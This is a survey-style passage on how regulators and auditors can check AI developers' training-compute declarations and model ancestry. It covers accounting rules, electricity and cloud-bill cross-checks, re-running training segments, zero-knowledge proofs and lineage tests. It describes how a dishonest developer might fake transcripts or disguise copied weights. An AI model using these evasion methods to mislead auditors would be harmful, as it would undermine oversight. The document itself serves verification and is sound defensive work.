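In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) use V3 as an example of counting too narrowly. V3 learned some of its reasoning from another DeepSeek model, R1, but its reported cost of less than $6 million excludes the cost of training R1. They argue that developers should count everything a project spends on computing, including teacher models, data preparation and abandoned versions. Otherwise, a developer could make a model look small by moving much of the work into activities that don't count.

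The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has recommended a narrower count that leaves out abandoned versions and repeated calculations. Erben and colleagues propose a count between the two. They would include computing that directly changes the released model's weights, and computing that depends on the model's current state, such as scoring its answers during reinforcement learning. They would exclude failed experiments and the generation of reusable training text, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's recital on compute mentions synthetic data. If a finished model teaches the model being trained in a way that depends on the latter's current state, they would count the computing used for teaching but not the computing used to train the teacher.

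The two papers also disagree about whether to exempt safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers have no reason to avoid it. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because the same techniques often make a model more capable. Both concerns are reasonable, but an exemption would make audits harder because the auditor would have to judge why the developer did the work as well as how much computing it used.

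These choices can change the result by far more than any error in the formulas. Suppose a developer builds a new model out of ten existing ones, each trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Counting only the largest gives a total of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP plus any new training, while counting all ten gives more than 10<sup>26</sup>. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest when a new model starts from existing ones. When a developer merges several specialised versions of the same model, they would count the shared original once and add the extra training for each version.

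Solar Open 2 raises a similar question, because Upstage copied about 2.3 per cent of its weights from the previous model. Casper and colleagues would normally exclude the compute used to train openly available models that a developer gets for free. They suggest an exception for a model that the same developer released shortly before the project, for example within six months, so all the compute for the earlier model might count towards Solar Open 2.

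An auditor cannot settle these disputes but can ask the developer which rule it followed. Casper and colleagues propose requiring a report that lists the activities counted, the estimates used and the reasons for any exemptions. This would let the auditor match each activity to a number of chip hours and recalculate the total under a different rule.

### Energy, cloud bills and invoices

Evidence from outside the company makes a false declaration harder to sustain, because the company cannot adjust every figure to fit. Erben and colleagues suggest estimating chip hours from the electricity a training run used. The AI Act already requires many developers to document their model's known or estimated energy consumption.

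Suppose that each of the invented company's chips, together with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts. Running 4,000 chips for 80 days would use about 10.8 gigawatt-hours of electricity. If the 3,000 undisclosed chips ran in the same building for the same 80 days, the total would be about 18.8 gigawatt-hours, and the difference would show in the meter readings.

The electricity readings have to cover the machines and dates of the declared run. If the company rents its chips, the electricity bill goes to the cloud provider and may include hundreds of other customers' use. Electricity use also doesn't show what the chips were doing, since a chip serving customers may use about as much power as one training a model. The company's own energy estimate is useless for this check if the company simply multiplied the declared chip hours by a standard power figure.

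Cloud providers have better information because they record which chips each customer used, and for how long, for billing. The provider's records for the invented company should show 7.68 million chip hours, and at $2 an hour the company's bank records should show payments of about $15.4 million. The auditor should get these records directly from the provider and the bank. Erben and colleagues note that a provider can also see whether a customer had thousands of chips connected by a fast network, which is a sign of a large training run.

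These records usually give an upper limit on the compute used for training, because a customer may leave some of the chips it pays for idle or use them for other work. They are less useful when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, or when the developer splits its work between providers. Erben and colleagues add that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, which makes it hard for the EU to compel disclosure. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their providers for the data and submit it as proof. Honest developers would have little reason to refuse, but this would not reliably expose false declarations, because a developer could leave out any provider it had not declared.

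Developers that own their chips have purchase invoices instead. These show who bought the chips, how many they bought and usually when the chips were due to arrive. If the invoices cover only 2,048 chips, a declaration of 4,000 needs another source for the rest. If most of the chips arrived in May, the company cannot have used them to start a run in March. As with cloud bills, the auditor should get copies directly from the seller.

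A developer's declared figures can also be checked against what it tells investors and customers. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn companies that the records they produce under state AI laws can now be compared in this way. Suppose that a developer reports 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to a regulator but tells investors that it spent $40 million renting H100s at $2 an hour to train the model. That money would pay for 20 million chip hours, enough for nearly 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. The developer may have spent some of it on research, but it would have to explain the difference. The comparison can expose misreporting because companies tend to understate compute to regulators and exaggerate it to investors.

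A regulator can also check whether a model performs unusually well for the compute its developer declared. More training compute generally improves performance, so Erben and colleagues recommend investigating such models. Unusually good performance can only suggest where to look, because better training data or a good teacher model can have the same effect.

### How many public claims can outsiders check?

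Most outsiders have no access to bills or meter readings and must rely on what developers publish. In *From Claim to Check*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Chaudhury tested whether this is enough. The study scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, each on six points. Only 21 per cent, or about 13 claims, could be verified directly from the information released with them. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the method and no access to the context in which the developer had tested the model.

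In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 pages describing models and 24 benchmark reports. About 38 per cent were well supported and 20 per cent had no adequate support. Safety claims were the least well supported, at 26 per cent.

Both studies were mainly about model performance and safety, so their percentages do not show how often compute figures can be verified. In principle, compute should be easier to check, because the calculation needs only a few numbers. But Upstage's "2M GPU Hours" has the ambiguous wording that Chaudhury found in other claims. To make a training run checkable, a developer would need to publish the active parameters, the chip type, the number format, and the tokens and chip hours for each stage of training.

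## Re-running parts of the training to test the log

A developer can choose declared figures that agree with one another, but it is harder to invent a training log that matches the results when someone repeats the training. Repeating a whole frontier run costs too much, so checkers repeat a few short stretches chosen at random.

To re-run parts of the training, the checker needs a training transcript from the developer: the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved along the way. The checkpoints divide the run into segments. To test a segment, the checker loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the same data with the same settings, and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. If the two are very close, training on that data leads from one checkpoint to the other. If they are far apart, something in the developer's account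 of that segment is probably wrong.

If the invented company saved a checkpoint every hour, its 80-day run has 1,920 segments of 360 steps each. Repeating one segment takes 4,000 chips for an hour, which costs $8,000 at $2 per chip hour.

### Three versions of the method

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed the method in 2021 and called it proof-of-learning. They wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model, reasoning that only the party that trained it would have a convincing transcript. As Shavit (2023) describes the procedure in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the checker confirms that the starting weights look random, chooses several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, and re-runs the training between them. This guards against someone who has obtained the finished model and wants to fake a transcript with less computation than training the model would take.

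Shavit is more concerned about a developer that did train the model but wants to hide how. Such a developer can start from the true transcript, and might spend more on concealing a banned dataset than it spent on the original run. In his framework, AI chips would occasionally log a hash of the weights in their memory, and the developer would have to supply a transcript that accounts for every hash. He calls the problem of checking these transcripts proof-of-training-transcript, and leaves it unsolved.

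*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses a narrower problem, proof-of-training-data, in which the checker wants to know which data produced the weights. It presents several tests and the results of trying them on small language models.

| | Proof-of-learning | Proof-of-training-transcript | Proof-of-training-data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Did this party train the model? | Which data and settings produced these weights? | Which data produced these weights? |
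| Likely cheat | An outsider who spends less than the original training cost | The developer, who may spend more | The developer, who may spend more |
| Main tests | Random-looking start, re-run segments | None settled; Shavit suggests early commitments and secret tests | Re-run segments, memorisation tests, a starting point fixed by the data |
| Cost | Depends on how many segments the checker repeats | Unknown; Shavit thinks developers would accept 1% far more readily than 20% | As little as 1.3% of the original compute, plus any re-runs |

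None of the three has a mathematical guarantee. Choi and colleagues describe their tests as an opening proposal and expect other researchers to look for ways around them.

### How many segments to check

Suppose that a share *f* of the segments is false. A segment picked at random is then genuine with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent picks are all genuine with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore:

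1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

This assumes that a false segment always fails when the checker repeats it.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 60 checks catch one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

For the invented company, 60 checks would cost $480,000, or about 3 per cent of the cost of the original compute. That is a reasonable price for near certainty that the company did not fabricate 5 per cent or more of its run.

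Random checks are likely to miss small falsifications. If two of the run's 1,920 one-hour segments were false, 60 checks would probably miss both. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, the checker would have to repeat about 1,500 segments, which would save little work compared with repeating the whole run. Random checks are therefore good evidence that most of the training happened as described, but not that the company never trained briefly on a particular book or set of test answers.

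The formula depends on the number of segments checked, not their length, so shorter segments make checking cheaper. If the company saved a checkpoint every six minutes, 60 checks would cost only $48,000. But the checkpoints would take up ten times as much storage, about 3,840 terabytes for the weights alone. They also need to include the running averages that most training methods keep from earlier steps, because a repeat without them won't match the original run.

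Several checkers can share the work. In *SEDULity* (2025), a scheme for blockchains, each member of a group re-runs its own random selection of stages, and the others repeat any stage that a member reports as false. Six checkers who each test ten stages have about the same chance of catching a false one as one checker who tests 60.

A checker can choose some segments deliberately as well as picking others at random. To test whether the company trained from scratch, the checker should always re-run the first segment. Segments in which the weights changed by an unusually large amount are also worth re-running.

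### Why an honest repeat rarely matches exactly

Aguirre and Millet warn that identical runs can end in different weights. The main cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format can't hold enough digits to store 100,000,001. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1.

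An AI chip performs thousands of additions in parallel and may combine the results in a different order each time, which can slightly change the total. These differences carry over into the next step and grow as training continues. Changing the type of chip makes this worse. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that chips differ in how many computing units they have and how their memory works, so software divides the same sum differently on an Nvidia H100 than on an older V100. The resulting models can be about equally accurate overall but give very different predictions.

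Checkers therefore test short segments, where the differences have little time to grow, and accept small mismatches. Choi and colleagues measure how far the repeated weights end up from the recorded ones, then divide this by the average distance the two sets of weights moved during the segment. If both moved a distance of 10 and finished 0.2 apart, the error is 2 per cent. The segment passes if the error is below a set tolerance.

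If the tolerance is too tight, honest developers fail, and if it is too loose, false segments pass. A sensible way to set it is to repeat an honest segment several times and measure how much the results differ. The checker should do this on the same type of chip that the developer used.

The alternative is to make the chips add in a fixed order, so that a repeat matches to the last digit and the checker need only compare hashes. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s by 1.6 per cent with texts of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2 per cent with texts of 8,192. The slowdown would be greater in large runs that split each layer of the model between chips, because the fixed-order settings tested cut the speed of one type of communication between those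 chips by 64 to 89 per cent. The paper proposes writing special software to avoid this.

Exact matching also has to allow for faulty hardware. Chips occasionally make an error without reporting it, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip hours. At those rates, the invented company's 7.68 million chip hours would contain roughly 77 to 768 errors. If the errors fell at random and each one altered the weights, between 4 and 33 per cent of the hour-long segments would fail an exact comparison even if the company had been honest. How to tell these errors from deliberate changes is an open question, so a failed segment should prompt further questions before any accusation.

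### Making a false transcript harder to write

Researchers later constructed false transcripts that passed the early proof-of-learning checks. Most defences against such transcripts limit what a developer can choose after it knows how the training run turned out.

The simplest safeguard is to require commitments before and during training. A developer that writes its transcript afterwards already knows the final weights and can tailor it to fit them. Shavit therefore suggests that the developer commit to the settings and training data at the start. *OVIG* (2026) has the developer publish the training rules and Merkle roots of the starting model and dataset before training begins. Checkers can then work out in advance which data belongs in each step. The developer should also submit a timestamped hash of each checkpoint during the run, and the checker should choose which segments to re-run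 only after receiving those hashes.

Choi and colleagues go further and derive the starting weights from the data. Training software generates random starting weights from a short number called a seed. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes with a small number it chooses, and hashes the result to get the seed. A public formula then turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later changes even one character of the dataset, it gets a different seed, and therefore starting weights and a data order that don't match the checkpoints it has already saved.

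This would help check the invented company's claim to have trained from scratch. The checker could generate the starting weights from the seed and compare them with the first checkpoint, rather than rely on an engineer having typed "random" into a field. If the company had really begun with another developer's weights, it would need a series of checkpoints that led from the generated weights to its finished model and passed the other tests.

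One of those tests relies on the fact that just after a model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage better than similar text it has not seen, and that this advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues score the advantage by subtracting the model's error on the passage from its average error on text held back from training. If the transcript is true, the score for each batch of data should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that batch.

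They found this pattern in a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. The pattern was clearer in larger models, tested up to 1 billion parameters, but it weakened towards the end of training, when each step changes the weights less. Using only 1 per cent of the data, the test could distinguish honest segments from ones where training had skipped 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the declared text. The test gives an upper limit on how much text was skipped, so the checker still has to repeat a suspicious segment to confirm that text was skipped.

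Repeating a training segment can reveal undisclosed data, which the memorisation test cannot do because the checker doesn't have that data to test. Choi and colleagues secretly added 50 per cent more web text to some segments and 5 per cent of computer code to others. In both cases, repeating the segment produced weights measurably far from the recorded ones. The altered segments also stood out because their weights had moved further than usual.

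The 1.3 per cent overhead covers the memorisation test on 1 per cent of the data and the checks on the seed and data order, but not repeating any segments. In the GPT-2 experiment, each segment was an eighteenth of the run, so repeating one would have added another 5.6 per cent.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that these checks would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, so the method cannot yet settle a copyright claim. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data as it goes and the developer cannot commit to data that doesn't exist yet. This is a serious gap now that developers such as Upstage use reinforcement learning extensively.

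### SciCheck: testing the formula

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the sampling formula. Its system is for scientists who want to check one another's results. One scientist publishes the dataset, model design and settings, then trains a model and uses a Merkle root to commit to the checkpoints from each epoch (one pass through the training data). A second scientist repeats ten random segments of 50 steps each.

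The second scientist also trains a separate model under the same plan and uses it to build a program that looks for statistical anomalies in the numbers the first scientist recorded at each step. When part of a run had never taken place and its recorded numbers were invented to imitate real ones, neither this program nor any other statistical method tested did much better than chance at detecting the invention.

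Repeating segments worked much better. Nguyen and colleagues did 2,700 training runs on three kinds of small model. They compared the formula's prediction for ten checks with the share of partly invented runs that passed.

| Share of the run that never happened | Predicted to pass, at most | Actually passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

Only one result was well above the prediction. For an image model, 22 of 45 invented runs passed. In 21 of those, the ten checks missed every false segment. In the other, the checker drew a partly real segment whose error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65. The tolerance was that loose because the image model's calculations did not repeat exactly. For some of these models it reached 0.84, close to the error of 1 for a segment with no training at all. The formula's reliability therefore depends on the tolerance.

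SciCheck rejected 4.4 per cent of honest runs of the image model and no honest runs of the other two models. It caught every run in which the scientist had tampered with each training step or mislabelled some of the data, because these changes affect every segment.

Nguyen and colleagues found two weaknesses in their own design. Their plan to reveal the checker's choices one epoch at a time would give the scientist too much information, because the scientist must not learn which segments will be repeated until the whole run is committed. They suggest deciding on each segment separately, so that the scientist can't predict later choices from earlier ones. The checker should also confirm that each segment starts from the weights where the last one ended, and that the final segment ends at the model the scientist submitted. Otherwise the segments might belong to a different run.

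These results are hard to extend to frontier models. The largest model in the study had about 500,000 parameters, and the invented company's model has 200,000 times as many. The public ledger for the commitments also does not exist yet. Checking a run cost 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as training the model again, mostly because of the checker's own training run. For the invented company, that would be $23 million to $35 million. But repeating the segments took less than 1.5 seconds and accounted for most of the accuracy. A checker of large models would do better to drop the judge and set the tolerance by repeating a few segments.

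### Who would hold the data and weights

To repeat a segment, a checker needs the training data for that segment, the code and a full copy of the weights, which are the developer's main secrets. Choi and colleagues assume the developer trusts the checker with all of this, and leave the problem of confidentiality to others.

Shavit proposes a procedure in which neither side holds the other's secrets. The developer would first give the checker only hashes of the transcript. The two would then set up a cluster of chips that both trust, disconnected from the outside world. The developer would load the real data and weights onto the cluster, which would confirm that they match the hashes and re-run the chosen segments of training. The checker would learn only whether the tests passed. The same cluster could also check the data against a rule, for example by searching it for banned material.

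Building such a cluster would be difficult. It would need chips of the same type as the developer's, and enough of them to repeat a segment in a reasonable time. The two sides would also have to agree on who supplies and guards the machines, which would be especially hard if they are rival governments.

The developer could instead do most of the computation on its own chips. Choi and colleagues suggest that the checker pick a segment and ask the developer to repeat it while saving checkpoints more often. The checker then picks one of the resulting shorter segments and asks the developer to do the same with that. For the invented company, an hour of 360 steps could be split into ten segments of 36 steps, and one of those into nine segments of four. The checker would have to repeat only four steps, though it would still need the weights to do so.

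*Training Witnesses* (2026) also relies on hardware attestation. Its checker first verifies that approved software produced the training record. It then computes a short fingerprint from the finished weights and looks for it in the record to confirm that the record belongs to this model. Finally, it checks that sampled updates follow the declared training method. The checker doesn't have to trust the developer as much, but it does have to trust the chip manufacturer.

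### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to share the data and weights. It lets a developer convince a checker that a statement about secret information is true without revealing the information.

The developer first commits to its data and weights by giving the checker only their hashes. As *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains, the developer then expresses the computation as a set of equations in whole-number arithmetic. Software produces a proof that the committed data and weights satisfy the equations, which the checker then verifies. Verifying the proof usually takes far less work than repeating the computation, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cryptographic tools for AI.

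*ZKBoost* (2026) applies the method to a simpler type of model and defines what the proof guarantees. Anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset and a model that results from running the stated training procedure on it. The proof reveals nothing about the dataset or the model beyond the commitments.

This is a stronger result than a successful repeat of a few segments, but it doesn't show where the data came from. If the invented company had trained on another firm's model outputs, its proof would still be valid. The secrecy could make this harder to discover, because the checker would never see the text.

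The main obstacle is the computing time that proofs require. The largest model for which researchers have proved actual training steps has 13 billion parameters. They used a system called VeriLoRA, which covers only LoRA fine-tuning, a method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step on a single Nvidia A100, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds each, proving the invented company's 691,200 steps one after another would take almost five and a half years, and those steps are far larger than the ones VeriLoRA proved.

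Proofs of full training have been limited to smaller models. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, zkDL, an earlier system for image models, handled tens of millions of parameters. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that another system, Kaizen, produces 1.63-megabyte proofs that take the same effort to check however long the training was. The main difficulty has therefore been producing the proofs, not their size.

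*zkLLMPoT* (2026) also reaches 13 billion parameters. Proving took 8.3 times as long for a model 104 times larger, 130.6 seconds instead of 15.7. But these times are for a 512-token text, whereas the invented company's model processed about 26 million tokens in every step. The timed proof covers the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions. Training also requires a backward pass to work out how to adjust the weights.

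Many of these systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one a chip normally performs, because whole-number equations cannot easily reproduce the chip's rounding. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025), the developer trains with simplified arithmetic to suit the proof, and the resulting models are 2 to 3 per cent worse on perplexity. A frontier developer might well refuse to accept that loss in exchange for a proof.

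### The 2026 proposal for frontier models

Baker and colleagues estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a developer could limit the increase to 2 to 10 per cent by proving only random samples of the work and by proving the chip's own arithmetic, including its rounding.

Before training, the developer would publish a hash that commits it to the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights. During training, the developer's chips would hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step. Devices on the network would separately hash the traffic between servers, so that the developer could not invent a run.

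The checker would later choose a step at random and specific numbers within it. The developer would load the saved weights, repeat the step on its own chips and produce a zero-knowledge proof that those numbers match the earlier hashes and follow from the declared calculation. The developer would not have to share its data or weights, and the checker would not need a cluster of matching chips.

The sampling formula also applies within each step. If at least 1 per cent of the entries in a table of results were wrong, a checker who tested 4,605 random entries would have about one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> of missing all the errors. If only 0.1 per cent were wrong, the same confidence would require 46,052 checks.

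The proposal could also enforce a limit on training compute. The developer would declare a maximum at the start, and each proof would include a running total that must stay below it. The proposal might have caught the invented company if it had used 3,000 undisclosed chips and declared fewer tokens to make the figures agree. The company would have trained on 1.75 times as much text as it declared, so about 43 per cent of its training steps would contain text from outside the committed dataset. Nine random checks of the input text would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one such step.

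The costs are mostly estimates. For a $100 million training run like that of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the developer to spend an extra $2 million to $10 million, mainly on making the chips add in a fixed order. They estimate that a realistic set of proofs would cost about $326,000. They measured the cost of fixed-order arithmetic only on the much smaller Llama model, and have not yet measured how fast the proofs would run. They think a working prototype would take about three years.

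The design does not yet cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning, training across several data centres or traffic between chips in the same server. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, and Upstage trained its specialist versions of Solar Open 2 partly through reinforcement learning, so the design could not fully check either model.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and consider the backward pass the riskiest. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a complete language model using a chip's normal arithmetic. Their first target is a model with a million parameters, and they say a fundamental obstacle at that stage would mean redesigning the whole scheme.

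## Comparing the model itself with its claimed ancestry

Re-running a training segment and proving it in zero knowledge both require the developer's cooperation. Without that cooperation, a checker can still examine the finished model, because a model built from another one keeps traces of the original. If the invented company's engineer loaded another developer's published weights but logged the starting weights as "random", the company's model should resemble the published one more closely than chance would explain.

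Fine-tuning slightly changes most of a model's weights, which gives the file an unrelated hash. The checker therefore can't use hashes here and has to measure how similar the two models are, then decide how much similarity is suspicious.

### How much similarity chance can explain

Lineage testing estimates the probability, called a p-value, that two models would look at least as similar as observed if they had been trained independently. A p-value of 0.001 means that only one independently trained model in 1,000 would look this similar. The chance that the models are independent also depends on how plausible the suspicion that they are related was before the test, so it is not necessarily 0.1 per cent.

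A checker normally sets a threshold in advance and treats any p-value below it as a match. A threshold of 0.01 gives a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, meaning that 1 per cent of independent models will match by accident. The chance of at least one false alarm rises when a checker compares one suspect with many possible ancestors. For 50 statistically independent comparisons at this threshold, it is about 40 per cent. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.0002.

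The harder problem is knowing how similar independent models normally are. Developers use similar designs and train on much of the same public text, so their models can be alike without one being copied from another. If a test underestimates this ordinary similarity, its p-values will be too small and it will wrongly flag honest developers' models as copies.

### Tests on weights and tests on outputs

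A checker who has both models' weights can compare them directly. Training from scratch starts from random numbers, so the weights in matching positions of two independent models are normally unrelated. The correlation between two unrelated blocks of 4,096 by 4,096 weights (about 16.8 million numbers each) would typically be about 0.0002, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. A lightly fine-tuned copy would have a correlation close to 1 with the original, so comparing blocks this large rarely gives an ambiguous result.

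A dishonest developer can disguise copied weights. The units inside a layer have no natural order, so a short program can rearrange them, and the weights connected to them, without changing any of the model's answers. A position-by-position comparison would then find almost no similarity. Some methods therefore compare quantities that rearrangement doesn't change. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) lists several approaches based on weights, including one that traces a model to its random starting weights.

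Often the suspect model is available only through a chat service, and the checker must compare outputs instead.

| | Tests on weights | Tests on outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Both files of weights | The ability to send prompts, and sometimes the model's probabilities |
| Typical cause of a false alarm | Weights that do not start out random | Independent training on similar text |
| How a copied model might escape | Rearranged units, heavy retraining | Heavy retraining, altered or filtered answers |
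| Effect of distillation | No inherited weights to find | The student may answer like its teacher |

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, give an example of an output comparison wrongly indicating that two models were related. They applied an earlier test, which counts how often two models choose the same next token, to two versions of Pythia, a family of open research models. One version was trained on a public dataset and the other, in a separate run, on the same dataset with duplicates removed. The two versions agreed on 80 per cent of tokens, while one of them agreed on only 77 per cent with its own fine-tuned version. The test gave a p-value of about 0.00001 for the two versions, although they were independent.

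### The training-order test

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this problem by testing for a pattern that similar training data cannot explain. Developers usually shuffle their training text, so each model trains on it in a random order. A model predicts passages from late in its training run slightly better than passages from early in it, and a copy should inherit this pattern. An independent model should not predict the original's later passages any better, even if it trained on the same passages in a different order.

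The original developer, or an auditor with its training records, runs the test as follows:

1. Pick a random sample of passages from the training data and note when the original model read each one.
2. Measure how well the suspect model predicts each passage, using the logarithm of the probability it gives to the text.
3. Subtract the same measurement for a reference model that is known to be independent. This removes most of the difference between easy and hard passages.
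4. Rank the passages by this score and by their position in training, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

In symbols, the test statistic is:

*ρ*( log *P*<sub>suspect</sub>(*x*) − log *P*<sub>reference</sub>(*x*), *t* )

Here *x* is a passage, *t* is its position in the training order, and *ρ* is the rank correlation.

The shuffle lets the checker calculate the false-alarm rate exactly. If the suspect is independent, the true order is no more likely to match its scores than any other random order. The checker could shuffle the positions 10,000 times and count how often a shuffled order correlates with the scores at least as well as the true one. In practice, a standard formula gives the answer without the shuffling.

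The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. With 10,000 passages, a correlation of 0.01 would arise by chance about one time in six. With a million passages, that probability falls below 10<sup>−23</sup>.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on 41 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, another open family. Both families suit the test because their developers published the training data and its order.

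| Models tested | Result |
|---|---|
| 29 models fine-tuned from Pythia | p-value of 10<sup>−8</sup> or less for all but four |
| 12 models based on OLMo | Below 10<sup>−4</sup> for all, and below 10<sup>−13</sup> for all but three |
| Six models unrelated to the Pythia training orders tested | Above 0.1 in every comparison |

The four Pythia exceptions all had about 1.4 billion weights, the smallest size tested. Three of them were much worse at predicting the original training text, with errors of 4.5 to 5.6 compared with about 3 for the model they came from. Someone could escape the test by heavily retraining a stolen model, but might ruin much of what made it worth stealing. Ordinary further training is less effective at escaping the test. After another 70,000 training steps, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights still had a p-value of about 10<sup>−66</sup> when tested against the first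 70,000 steps of its run.

The test also exposed a false record for a widely used Pythia model, whose documentation says it was trained on the deduplicated dataset. The model's p-value was 0.91 against that dataset's training order, but about 10<sup>−60</sup> against the original dataset's. Somebody had apparently mislabelled the file, which researchers had been using to study how training works.

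### What the test needs, and what a match means

The main obstacle is that the test requires the training order, and most developers keep their training data secret. They can still run the test privately on anyone else's model. To let outsiders check the result, Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the order, such as the sequence in which Wikipedia articles appeared in training.

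The amount of text used ranged from 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for Pythia to between 1 million and 5 million passages for OLMo. The strength of the result depends heavily on the reference model. In one trial with 20 million tokens, the p-value was 0.21 with no reference model, 0.008 with a Llama model, and about 10<sup>−19</sup> with a closely related Pythia model. A frontier developer may have no independent model that similar to its own, and would then need more text.

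The checker can run the test without the suspect model's probabilities, though they help. When a paid service returns only text, as many do, the checker can ask for the next word and record whether it is right. This method gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an OLMo model, using 3 million passages and one attempt at each. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that testing a model through a commercial service would cost about $179 at May 2025 prices, which is far less than the cost of re-running even one hour of the invented company's training.

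Sometimes a checker has only text that the suspect model produced, such as posts on social media. One version of the test looks for overlaps between this text and different stages of the training data, but needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs only a few hundred tokens but more compute, because the developer repeats the last part of its own training with the data reshuffled and checks whether the original model predicts the text better than the retrained copies do. In trials on very small models, this version stopped working once the suspect had been fine-tuned on about 1 per cent as much data as the original training run used.

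A low p-value shows that the suspect model depends on the training order, usually because its weights were copied. But the Pythia models of different sizes, which were trained on the same data in the same order, each gave an extremely low p-value for that order even though each started from its own random weights. If a developer publishes its training order, another company could therefore train its own model from scratch in that order and fail the test. The test works with a public order, but a match is easier to interpret when the order is secret.

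An accuser could also fake its training order by measuring which passages the suspect model predicts best and listing those last. A commitment to the order, timestamped before the suspect model was released, rules this out.

### Three methods from 2026

Most checkers will not have anyone's training order, so researchers have kept working on methods that need only the models' answers. Three 2026 papers on such methods differ mainly in how they handle independent models that happen to be similar.

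*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether a suspect model derives from an original by checking whether they make the same unusual mistakes, which are stronger evidence than shared correct answers. The program goes through 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keeps 40 on which the original confidently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives. It then asks the suspect model these questions, with the options in several different orders. In one example, a fine-tuned version of the original gave the same answer as the original on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so on 10.

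Stemma's evaluation covered 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, and 98 of the pairs were related. The related models included fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions. With the threshold set to give a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, Stemma found 87.8 per cent of the related pairs, compared with 19.4 per cent for the best of four earlier methods. Much of that gap came from differences in prompt formatting. When every model received plain prompts, Stemma found 89.8 per cent and the best earlier method found 81.6 per cent.

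Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is high for a regulator that screens many models. Suppose it tests 1,000 models against one original and 10 of them are derived from it. It would expect to catch about nine of those and wrongly flag about ten of the others, so more than half its accusations would be false. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a score as the only basis for an accusation. They also did not test the method against a developer who knows which questions it uses and retrains the model to answer them differently.

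*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for comparing a suspect model with a whole pool of possible ancestors at once. The method tests whether any candidate is significantly closer to the suspect than the rest of the pool and, if so, moves the closest one to a list of likely ancestors. It repeats this until no remaining candidate passes the test. The list can be empty or contain several models, which is useful for merged models and chains of fine-tuning.

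The test used 455 models with up to 3 billion weights each. When a pool of 50 candidates contained two true ancestors, the list included both in 96 per cent of cases and averaged 2.1 models. On a separate set of models, the method also worked well on pools that contained no ancestor, while methods that judged each candidate separately produced more false alarms as the pool grew.

The guarantee in the paper's title is that, with enough prompts, the list should include all the true ancestors in the pool at least 95 per cent of the time. This limits how often the method misses an ancestor, but not how often it lists a model that isn't one. A candidate trained on the same text as the suspect may be closer to it than the other candidates are, and the method would then probably list it. The method also can't find an ancestor that isn't in the pool. Qiu and colleagues suggest using the p-value as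 a "Non-Infringement Score", but a high p-value shows only that no candidate stood out. Whether a derived model infringes anyone's rights depends on the licence.

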